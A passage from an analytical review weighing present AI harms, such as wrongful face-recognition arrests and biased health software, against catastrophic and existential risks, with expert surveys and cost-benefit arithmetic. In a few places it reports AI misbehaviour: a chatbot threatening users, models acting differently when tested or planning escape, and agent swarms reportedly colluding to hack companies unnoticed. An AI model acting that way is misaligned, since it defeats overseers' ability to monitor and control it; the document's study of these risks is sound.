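| Fraction by which the programme cuts the risk (*r*) | Probability of disaster at which the programmes are equal (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | None: it would have to be 200% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 0.4% |

The ranking depends on *r* as much as on *p*. Suppose two people agree that the chance of disaster is 5%. If one thinks the programme would cut that chance by 1%, she expects it to avert 500 deaths and should prefer the audits. If the other thinks it would cut the chance by 10%, he expects it to avert 5,000 and should prefer to work on the disaster. Arguing about the 5% won't settle their disagreement. If *r* is below 0.2%, the audits are the better choice even when the disaster is certain.

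The arithmetic also illustrates Price's point that the size of the disaster matters. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people, *p* × *r* needs to be only 0.00000025 for a programme to match the audits. A programme that cuts the risk by 1% would reach that figure if the chance of extinction were 1 in 40,000.

The sum counts only deaths, so it leaves out people who have been jailed or defrauded because of a system, as well as what a wrongdoer owes a victim. It also treats 2,000 lives that a programme will almost certainly save as equal to a 0.2% chance of saving a million, though many people would choose to save the 2,000 and would not be irrational to do so.

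### Lead time, irreversibility and neglect

Three further arguments support working on future disasters now, before the dangerous systems exist. They mostly concern *r*, because they give reasons to think early work does more good than late work.

One argument is that protections must be ready before the system that needs them, and they take years to develop. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) cites a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. The internet's designers built it as an academic tool without security in mind, and decades of patches have not made it secure. Flaws in a solution can also take years to find. A peer-reviewed proof of the four colour theorem in mathematics stood for years before someone found the mistake. Safety rules also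 tend to follow a catastrophe, which is too late to prevent the first one.

The 75% figure may not carry over to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that safety methods from older kinds of engineering may not suit machine learning, and the same could be true of statistics about when important decisions are made. Companies replace their models often, so some bad early choices may not last. People who start very early also risk protecting against the wrong design, which was roughly Andrew Ng's objection in 2015. That objection is much weaker now that the most capable systems are available to study.

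Irreversibility is another reason not to wait. Engineers normally learn from accidents. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reconstructs the shuttle's risk over 30 years and finds that it hardly improved during the first 25 flights. The risk eventually fell by almost a factor of ten, but it fell significantly only after events such as the losses of Challenger and Columbia had made the causes obvious. NASA could learn this way because it survived its accidents, whereas nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. The argument is weaker for a disaster that killed a million people, because the survivors could still learn from it.

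Delay can do irreversible damage too, since people may die of diseases that better AI would have cured. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites other economists' finding that postponing a transformative technology can be best when it could do irreversible harm. But he also reports a surprising result from his own earlier research, that people may do well to accept fairly large risks to get AI if it would lower death rates. This counts against stopping AI, but not against spending money to make it safer.

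The argument from neglect is that when few people work on a problem, the next person to join can pick up promising ideas that nobody has tried. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) put spending on AI safety and alignment research (work on making systems do what people intend) at close to zero percent of the world's economic output, and tiny even compared with the AI industry's research budget. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. The paper calculated that even if this probability were only 1%, a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid such an outcome.

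That calculation compares a risky future with one in which the good outcome is certain, which means setting *r* at 100% in the example above. It therefore gives the value of complete safety, if that were achievable. People also neglect some problems because nobody knows how to make progress on them, and one more researcher working on such a problem may achieve very little.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

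People who take the risk of extinction seriously largely agree with critics that nobody has a sound method for estimating it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that each estimate of p(doom) reflects one person's judgement about matters such as how fast AI will develop, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will respond.

Estimates of the risk vary widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives their median as 5% and their mean as 16.2%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Elsewhere, estimates from specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) have differed about tenfold. An audience at Harvard answered an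 adapted version of the 2023 survey's question before an event, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). This higher figure may partly reflect the slightly different wording and advances in AI since the survey, but people who choose to attend such an event are also probably more worried than most.

Kauk also asked 241 language models the 2023 question. Their answers varied far less than the researchers' did, with a median of 10% and nine in ten between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so it would be a mistake to treat their answers as a second opinion. Someone who asks a chatbot about the risk may wrongly conclude that there is a consensus.

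Breakthrough Journal published a different objection in November 2026. Its two writers, who have spent much of their careers criticising environmentalists' predictions of apocalypse, argue that a single probability obscures how a disaster would happen. They discuss a 2025 study by RAND, a research organisation, which looked for ways that AI could cause extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because the world has too few working warheads to kill everyone, though enough to kill hundreds of millions or perhaps billions. The writers reasonably conclude that extinction is the wrong standard. They want governments to prepare for plausible catastrophes, and they think people misusing AI is a more obvious danger than AI acting for itself. This is a good reason to stop arguing about p(doom), but severe harms remain a high priority.

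Price answers the charge of guesswork by saying that risk managers always work with rough and disputed probabilities, and that doing nothing is also a choice. In the example above, if *r* is 10%, anyone who chooses the audits because they will avert more deaths is acting as if *p* were below 2%, even if they refuse to name a figure. Harry Jones describes a similar refusal at NASA in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. He writes that accident predictions during the Apollo programme were so appalling that managers ended the analysis to avoid alarming the public. The shuttle's designers then accepted a high risk that nobody had measured.

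A danger can be real even when experts disagree about how likely it is. Feynman found that the manufacturer's engineers put the chance of a space shuttle main engine failure at 1 in 10,000, engineers at a NASA centre put it at 1 in 300, and an independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Forecasters of extinction lack the test records that these engineers had.

Shulman and Thornley make a better reply in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They accept that the estimates are speculative, and that AI researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording. But an estimate doesn't have to be accurate if the argument only requires the true risk to exceed some low value. Even a 0.1% chance of extinction would be 10,000 times Price's figure for a flight. This seems enough to show that nobody should ignore the risk. It doesn't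 settle the ranking in the worked example, which depended on whether *p* was above 2% or 20%, because expert estimates fall on both sides of those thresholds.

### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough disaster matters even when it is very unlikely, people could justify almost anything by imagining a larger one. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story about an unarmed mugger who asks for a man's wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. The man doesn't believe him. But however small a chance the man gives to the promise, the mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet looks like a good bet. Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong.

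Price thinks the objection is reasonable in general but irrelevant to AI, because experts put the probability of an AI disaster far above tiny. He would also rely on experts to tell serious warnings from silly ones. This is a fair reply to anyone who accepts the experts' estimates, but it won't persuade someone who thinks they are fiction.

Shulman and Thornley count only people alive now when they weigh the harm of extinction, and argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis still favours spending much more on prevention. Some longtermists argue for also counting the enormous number of people who would never be born. Shulman and Thornley say that this argument "overshoots", because governments that followed it would demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

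Shulman and Thornley take their figures largely from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord puts the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10%, multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Shulman and Thornley combine this with 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, and get at least a 17% chance of a disaster that kills five billion people or more. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these disasters in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Ord's numbers are also judgements, so the result is no more reliable than they are. But governments routinely deal with risks of this size, and the case for reducing this one doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people.

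Pascal's mugging can still arise when the probability of extinction is far from tiny, if *r*, the claimed reduction in that probability, is tiny. Suppose that the chance of extinction is 5% and that a single research project would reduce it by one part in a million. With eight billion people alive, the project would save 400 lives in expectation, more than many good health programmes. But nobody could ever find out whether it had any effect, and almost any project could claim as much. Funders can avoid this problem by asking for some evidence that a project works, such as a test on existing models, before they calculate how many lives it would save.

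### How much the work would help

A large survey gives a rough idea of what experts think *r* might be. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 by the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, first assuming that organisations and governments did nothing new about AI, and then assuming that they made practical, cost-effective efforts. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

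The experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or designing weapons, at 21.5% if nothing new is done and 12% with the practical efforts. For misalignment, where a system pursues goals that people did not intend, the efforts lowered their estimate by 8 percentage points to 9%. Both results imply that *r*, the share of the risk that the efforts would remove, is a little under a half.

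If that were right, work on future disasters would come out well ahead in the worked example. But the experts were considering efforts by governments and companies in general, which no single programme could match. Saeri and colleagues present the percentages as a summary of the experts' beliefs, and they deliberately kept their description of these efforts brief, so different experts may have imagined different policies. A financial loss could also count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. The experts also gave two risks, environmental harm and inequality with unemployment, more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even with the practical efforts, and people who campaign on present harms already work on both.

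Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, built the effectiveness of spending into his calculation, and like Shulman and Thornley he counted only people now alive. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person. How much a country should actually spend depends on what the money achieves. If *s* is the share of national output that goes on reducing the risk, Jones shows that at the best level of spending

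*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones takes 0.01 as a plausible minimum. With a risk of 1%, and a remaining life worth 180 times a year's consumption, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so the country should spend a little under 2% of its output. Halving the effectiveness lowers this figure as much as halving the risk does.

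In his fuller model, Jones assumed that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending was then 15.8% of output a year, or 8.3% if the risk was 0.5% instead of 1%. When he varied the assumptions at random, the best level averaged above 8%, but it was sometimes zero, typically because the risk was low and spending was ineffective.

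Jones's averages offer only limited reassurance about *r*, the share of the risk that money can remove. He let *r* vary evenly between zero and one, so it averaged a half, but neither he nor anyone else has data to support that range. If *r* is actually close to zero, most of the case for spending disappears, even if the danger is as great as Hinton fears.

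## The case that present and future harms are connected

People who make either of these cases assume that present and future harms compete for the same money and attention. Other writers think this is a mistake, because work on one kind of harm often helps with the other. Baum suggested in 2018 that people on both sides could cooperate on policy, safer designs and changing AI researchers' attitudes, and would achieve more this way than by arguing about which harms should come first.

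People who say that the harms are connected may mean any of four things:

- Shared causes: the same pressures or technical weaknesses produce both kinds of harm.
- Path dependence: decisions about today's systems limit what people can do about later ones.
- Risk factors: a present harm makes a separate disaster, such as a pandemic, more likely or harder to handle.
- Accumulation: many present harms together weaken a society until it can no longer recover from a shock.

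A present harm helps cause a later disaster only if it is a risk factor for that disaster or one of the harms that accumulate into it. If the present harm and the disaster merely share a cause, fixing every present harm could leave the danger unchanged.

### Shared causes

Brauner and Chan, who helped write the Statement on AI Risk and collect signatures for it, blame both present and future harms partly on engineers' inability to build systems that reliably do what they intend. Their example is software meant to direct health care to the patients who needed it most. Its designers used the cost of each patient's care as a measure of need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients, the software discriminated against them. A much more capable system with an equally bad measure of success could do far more damage.

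They also blame competition and weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority relied on risk profiles created with AI, hoping to be more efficient. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. The tax authority had no competitors, but like Microsoft, it acted hastily and had no one to stop it. The two research fellows who wrote in The Boston Globe put most of the blame on corporate incentives.

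Opaque models are another shared cause. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers both worry about systems whose workings nobody can follow. Ethics researchers tend to want explanations that people can act on when software decides against them, while safety researchers are more interested in looking inside a model to monitor and control it.

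Harms with the same cause may still need different remedies. The designers of the health software could have chosen a better measure of need, but that would not have taught anyone how to control a system that recognises when it is being tested. The argument for a shared remedy is stronger when the common cause is competition. A law that makes it expensive to release untested products should slow the release of both carelessly made chatbots and the systems that replace them.

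### Path dependence

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that people who worry about the long term should pay attention to present issues, because the policies, research directions and collaborations developed now could significantly affect what happens later. They thought people focused on present issues could also benefit from long-term forecasting and contingency planning.

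Bad habits are one way that present AI development could lead to future harm. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, imagine states or companies that skip safety checks in a race to build better AI. If they are still doing so when they develop a system with human-level general intelligence, the results could be catastrophic, even if skipping the checks had hurt nobody before then.

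This argument is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can rerun history with different policies. It seems stronger for institutions than for technical fixes. A fix for one model may not carry over to the next, whereas an agency set up to inspect face recognition software would still have its staff and legal powers years later.

Early choices can also commit people to the wrong approach. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, criticised the draft European AI Act for judging a risk's severity by the area in which people used a system. That works for software that controls a water supply, but they thought it could not capture every risk from AI. This path dependence gives people who fear later disasters a reason to join today's policy debates, but it does not show that whatever helps today's victims will also help later.

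### Present harms as risk factors

Toby Ord uses "existential risk factor" for something that may not threaten humanity's future by itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push them to develop or use weapons of mass destruction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that some documented effects of AI are risk factors too.

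One proposed chain of harms runs from social media to a pandemic. A company earns money from advertising, so it trains its recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees, to hold people's attention. Angry and emotional posts do this well, so the software promotes them. Users also see more of what they already believe. They become more hostile to their opponents and spread more false claims, and governments and other groups take advantage. In 2016, for example, Russia's Internet Research Agency used Facebook to assemble large groups of like-minded people and gradually made them more receptive to disinformation.

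Politicians then find it harder to compromise, so they fail to pass laws that would prepare the country for emergencies, and the public trusts them less. When a deadly virus arrives, fewer people quarantine, wear masks or get vaccinated. More people die as a result, and an extreme virus might permanently damage civilisation.

None of this requires AI more advanced than what existed in 2022, and false claims about vaccines spread widely on social media during the Covid-19 pandemic. But Covid-19 did not come close to ending civilisation, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate how much worse recommender systems would make a deadlier outbreak. They also chose to say little about AI's benefits. If AI speeds up vaccine development, it might save more people in a pandemic than misinformation kills.

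They drew a diagram of all their chains and made a tentative comparison. AI's effect on relations between states seemed especially important because it fed into five of the six sources of existential risk they considered. AI surveillance seemed less important because it fed into only one, the rise of a lasting repressive regime. They called such conclusions highly uncertain, and rightly, since one strong connection may matter more than five weak ones.

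### Accumulative risk

In the pandemic example, AI worsens a separate danger, the virus. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a disaster that AI's smaller harms could cause together. In this "accumulative" risk, the harms gradually weaken a society's ability to recover, until a shock it might once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with "decisive" risk, the more familiar idea that a superintelligent system might suddenly seize control or wipe people out. Climate change is a rough parallel to accumulative risk, because greenhouse gas emissions that each seem minor add up to a serious problem.

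Kasirzadeh's main example is a thought experiment set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, fakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

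Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them so divided that governments struggle to restore order. Faults in the AI systems used by hospitals and communication networks, which had caused little trouble in normal times, make the crisis worse. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

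Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected. Covid-19 began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Those economies also recovered, however, so the pandemic is evidence that damage spreads quickly, but not that it leads to irreversible collapse. Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small harms would interact. Kasirzadeh sees this as a reason to build systems that monitor for early signs of trouble, but admits that researchers don't yet know which thresholds to watch.

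The scenario shows that such a collapse is conceivable, but its numbers are invented and it relies on a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, which would be a catastrophe even for a healthy society. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to find accumulative risk less plausible than decisive risk, but many people doubt decisive risk too. Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version that is easier to accept, in which the harms might add up to a catastrophe from which humanity eventually recovers.

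If even the weaker version is right, people who fear catastrophe cannot dismiss fraud, surveillance or job losses as irrelevant. They could still ignore many individual harms, because Kasirzadeh does not claim that every social harm has existential consequences. The wrongful arrest of Angela Lipps would matter to this argument only as far as it made people trust the police and courts less.

### Measures that serve both, and measures that serve one

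Supporters of all four links tend to conclude that many measures would reduce both kinds of harm. Brauner and Chan propose four. Governments would monitor large uses of computing power, which would help the public influence what companies build. Independent auditors would examine AI laboratories, and national agencies would enforce safety standards. People would keep meaningful control over critical decisions. Companies would spend less on making systems smarter and more on making them safe, and governments would pay for much more research outside industry.

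Sætra and Danaher reach a similar view from ordinary risk management. Companies plan for small, likely losses, and they also plan for unlikely disasters, as Price's principle would require. Managers of a chemical company can guard against spills this year while preparing to change the whole business if they have to. They can tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A society has nobody to transfer its risks to, so it relies more on insurance, legal liability and direct regulation.

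Incident reporting, in which companies or outsiders record what went wrong, could also help address both present and future harms. A governance researcher interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) saw case studies of incidents as possible signs of future risks.

The table sorts some measures roughly by what they could do.

| Measure | Present harms | Severe future harms |
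|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Reveal groups for whom a system works badly | Test for dangerous abilities |
| Incident reporting | Shows which products keep hurting people | May give early warning |
| Liability | Compensates victims and deters carelessness | Deters carelessness, but may come too late to compensate anyone |
| A right to challenge automated decisions | Helps people whom software has wrongly accused or refused | Little use |
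| Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of deception | Little use for a face matcher or a benefits system | May expose a plan to escape control |
| International limits on training more advanced models | Leave existing products in use | Delay more dangerous systems |

Even the shared measures overlap less than one would expect from their names. An auditor who suspects bias compares a system's error rates for different groups. An auditor who suspects a model could escape control has to find out whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Both auditors could use the same legal right to inspect a company, but they would need different tests and probably different training.

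Kasirzadeh thinks decisive and accumulative existential risks need different institutions. Decisive risk needs central control of advanced AI, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. Accumulative risk needs many bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do. Kasirzadeh would combine the two approaches, with central oversight for the most advanced systems.

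Some safeguards conflict with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups, and a proof that training a system to be both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. They want researchers to study such conflicts systematically and find out who bears the harm.

### Resilience or alignment

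Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, agree that governments spend far too little on protection against catastrophes. But they reject the arguments for existential risk from AI, and in a 2026 essay they described AI as amplifying existing risks. They objected to treating AI's contribution to biological risk as a problem for alignment research. In their view, many of these dangers call for general resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks.

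Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is pandemics. In 2019 a report convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost only $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations, but governments never carried out most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward politicians for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one.

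Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in a worse state, because experts in the field rarely model catastrophic failures. Insurance can't make up for this. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, does not cover severe state-backed cyberattacks, because the losses could be far more than insurers could pay. Narayanan and Kapoor also take accumulative risk seriously. Their example is chatbots, which send far fewer readers to news sites than search engines do and so speed up the decline of journalism.

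Resilience helps whatever the cause of a disaster. Hospitals and vaccine factories are useful against a virus that came from a bat, a laboratory accident or a terrorist helped by a chatbot, so the case for funding them doesn't depend on how dangerous anyone thinks AI is. They also save lives in ordinary epidemics, which makes them one of the clearest examples of a measure that serves both sides of the dispute.

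Resilience has limits, because a system working against its operators might look for gaps in their defences, which a virus does not do. Resilience also doesn't make alignment unnecessary. If a model refuses to help design a virus, hospitals may have fewer outbreaks to deal with, although people who download a model can sometimes train it not to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think the possibility of swarms of AI agents taking over the internet deserves study. Their argument for spending much more on resilience is persuasive, but it is less persuasive as a case against alignment research.

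### How far the research communities overlap

If the harms are closely connected, one might expect the people who study them to work together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for signs of this in 3,555 papers collected up to July 2025. For AI ethics, they took all 1,775 papers published since 2018 at the field's two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection, for a total of 1,780 papers.

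They had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, give each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it dealt with the other field's positions and one for how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Scores of 1 and 2 counted as low. The results below exclude 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

| Category | Deals with the other field | Combines ideas | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% of the total |
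| Coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

"Disengagement" includes any paper that cites the other field only in passing, so the label does not necessarily mean a refusal to talk. Someone writing about a technical flaw in a loan algorithm may have no reason to discuss extinction. About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Open hostility was rare, though ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational.

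The exact percentages also make the scoring look more reliable than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for the first score and 0.38 for the second. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if those reasons seemed justified. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, which are therefore not an independent test of the model.

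Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked a random sample of only 100 papers from the disengaged group, which contained over 3,300. If the model misclassified even 2% of that group, about 67 papers belonged in other categories, more than the whole bridging category contained. They also left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer approach that brings social science into safety research, although they called it a natural candidate for bridging. It is safe to conclude that bridging papers are a small minority, but the exact count of 59 is uncertain.

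The fields overlapped mostly on questions of values. About 30% of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, for instance by using a safety method to decide whose values a system should follow. None of the bridging papers dealt with robustness against deliberate attacks, a topic in about 20% of the disengaged papers.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They used keywords and a language model to select the papers from the proceedings of 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. Of the shortest co-author chains linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, 58.0% ran through the best-connected 1% of authors.

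Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people and is fragile. But when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the best-connected 1% still carried 52.9% of the chains of co-authors. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, which would be true without any divide. Of the pairs with one researcher from each field, 16.9% were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. This is better evidence of separation, though the gap is modest.

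The study's keyword count also classed just over half of the researchers with two or more papers as mixed, meaning their work matched terms from both fields. Co-authorship can't show whether people read and use each other's ideas, and the study left out preprints, where much safety research first appears.

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. Of those surveyed, 77 identified with more than one research area. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines least often. One interviewee said that attempts to connect the fields at a conference meant to bring them together "didn't quite work this year". The team found most of its participants through that conference, so researchers in general may be even less interested in working with the other field.

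### Choices that remain

When the Statement on AI Risk appeared, the AI researcher Mark Riedl objected that research money and attention are limited. Sætra and Danaher answer that regulators may have enough attention for both kinds of risk, and that each risk should get effort in proportion to its seriousness. But people who disagree about how serious the risks are will also disagree about how much effort each should get.

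The invented audit programme from the last section shows how much a connection might change. It prevented 2,000 deaths over ten years. Suppose it also lowers a 5% chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by one hundredth, to 4.95%. That averts another 500 deaths on average, for a total of 2,500. A programme that cost the same but targeted only the disaster would avert 5,000 if it lowered the chance by a tenth, to 4.5%. The connection makes the audits a quarter more valuable, but it changes which programme is better only if the specialised one would lower the chance by between 4% and 5% of its original level.

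A broad coalition can also hide disagreement. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes several factions with different goals, including populists on the American right who fear the power of large AI companies. These populists might vote for the same law as Timnit Gebru or Geoffrey Hinton without agreeing on its purpose. Emily Bender has said that people who warn of extinction arrived late and ignored years of earlier criticism, so they are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms.

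In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas suggest a way around the dispute using the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. Both sides might, for example, support audits of algorithms or bans on some military uses of AI. Such an agreement may be enough to pass a law, but the disagreement is likely to return when an agency has to decide what its auditors should look for.

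In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, but they want the debate to move away from artificial general intelligence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour cooperation, but they warn that it can produce a false consensus and accept that the two fields may sometimes want incompatible things.

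Some future risks also have no clear counterpart among present harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves were a concern almost only in safety research. Making a face recognition system fairer does not teach researchers how to control a system that improves itself. Brauner and Chan concede that work on extinction risk sometimes has to differ from work on present harms.

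The number of such risks may be shrinking. Collusion between AI agents was on the same list of concerns, but Texas Public Radio reported in September 2026 that swarms of OpenAI's agents had worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself, without alerting anyone. Researchers can now study a real case of agents cooperating in ways nobody had approved. When a danger has never occurred in any form, there are no incidents to report, and auditors have to guess what to test for.

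## How well present harms are documented

Some of the present harms attributed to machine learning are well established. In other cases the damage is certain, but nobody has shown that a machine learning system caused it or made it worse. People who put present harms first usually describe both kinds as established facts.

### What has to be shown

To show that a learning system caused a harm, an investigator must identify an event, link it to the system, and compare what happened with what would have happened without the system. News reports describe the event and often the link, but rarely include the comparison.

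The arrest of Angela Lipps meets these requirements better than most cases. Biometric Update reported that, according to her lawsuit, she lived about 1,200 miles away and no witness from the banks had identified her. Without the face match, the police would have had no reason to suspect her. The suit says that West Fargo police reviewed the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, but Fargo police went ahead. If the suit is right, the arrest needed both the software's mistake and a careless investigation.

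Investigators usually have less evidence when the system is a chatbot, because the company holds the records. A draft of the European Union's code of practice, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), called for companies to send authorities the chain of events behind a serious incident and an analysis of its root cause, including the outputs that led to it. The public usually learns only what companies volunteer or what comes out in lawsuits.

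### Two early audits

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classifies faces as male or female. The test used photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

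Those error rates are out of date. In a second round of tests, published in 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to between 1.5% and 17%. Amazon, which the first audit did not test, had a rate of 31%. IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft began withdrawing its gender classification feature in 2022.

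*Gender Shades* tested software that guesses a person's gender, but people often cite it as proof that police software is biased. Police use programs that do a different task, comparing one face with many others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology provided better evidence in 2019, when it tested 189 face recognition algorithms. Many were 10 to 100 times as likely to confuse two different people who were Black or Asian as two who were white, though some of the most accurate showed little or no gap.

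Brauner and Chan's health-care example, in which software treated past spending as a measure of need, comes from the other famous audit. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients for a programme of extra care if the software scored them in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

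Obermeyer and colleagues also simulated selection without the bias. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the software's maker on a score that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

The study is among the strongest evidence of a biased system. But it measured who the software selected and did not follow the patients the software passed over, so nobody knows how many of them became sicker or died as a result.

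### Arrests after face matches

In one of the first known wrongful arrests involving face recognition, police in Georgia stopped Randal Quran Reid the day after Thanksgiving in 2022 and told him he was wanted in Louisiana, where he had never been. Kashmir Hill and Ryan Mac reported in *The New York Times* (2023) that police there had used face recognition on video of a man buying designer handbags with a stolen credit card. The detective's warrant application mentioned only a "credible source". Reid spent nearly a week in jail before officials withdrew the warrant.

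In a similar case, a Florida facial recognition system listed Robert Dillon as a possible match for a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reported in June 2026 that at least 15 wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition were known in the United States. By September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research and advocacy group, knew of at least 16.

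The law has begun to restrict arrests based on face recognition. In a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, another wrongly arrested man, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a face match alone. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue the detective who had him arrested for check fraud. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

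Sixteen is almost certainly too low. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union says police sometimes deliberately don't record that they used the software, so some defendants never find out. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes a man who was misidentified by a casino's cameras as a banned customer. An officer arrested him even though his driving licence gave a different name. In his lawsuit, he claims that Reno police have made thousands of unlawful arrests based on face matches. Even if that is true, many of those people may have been correctly identified, because an arrest without enough evidence is unlawful even when police have the right person.

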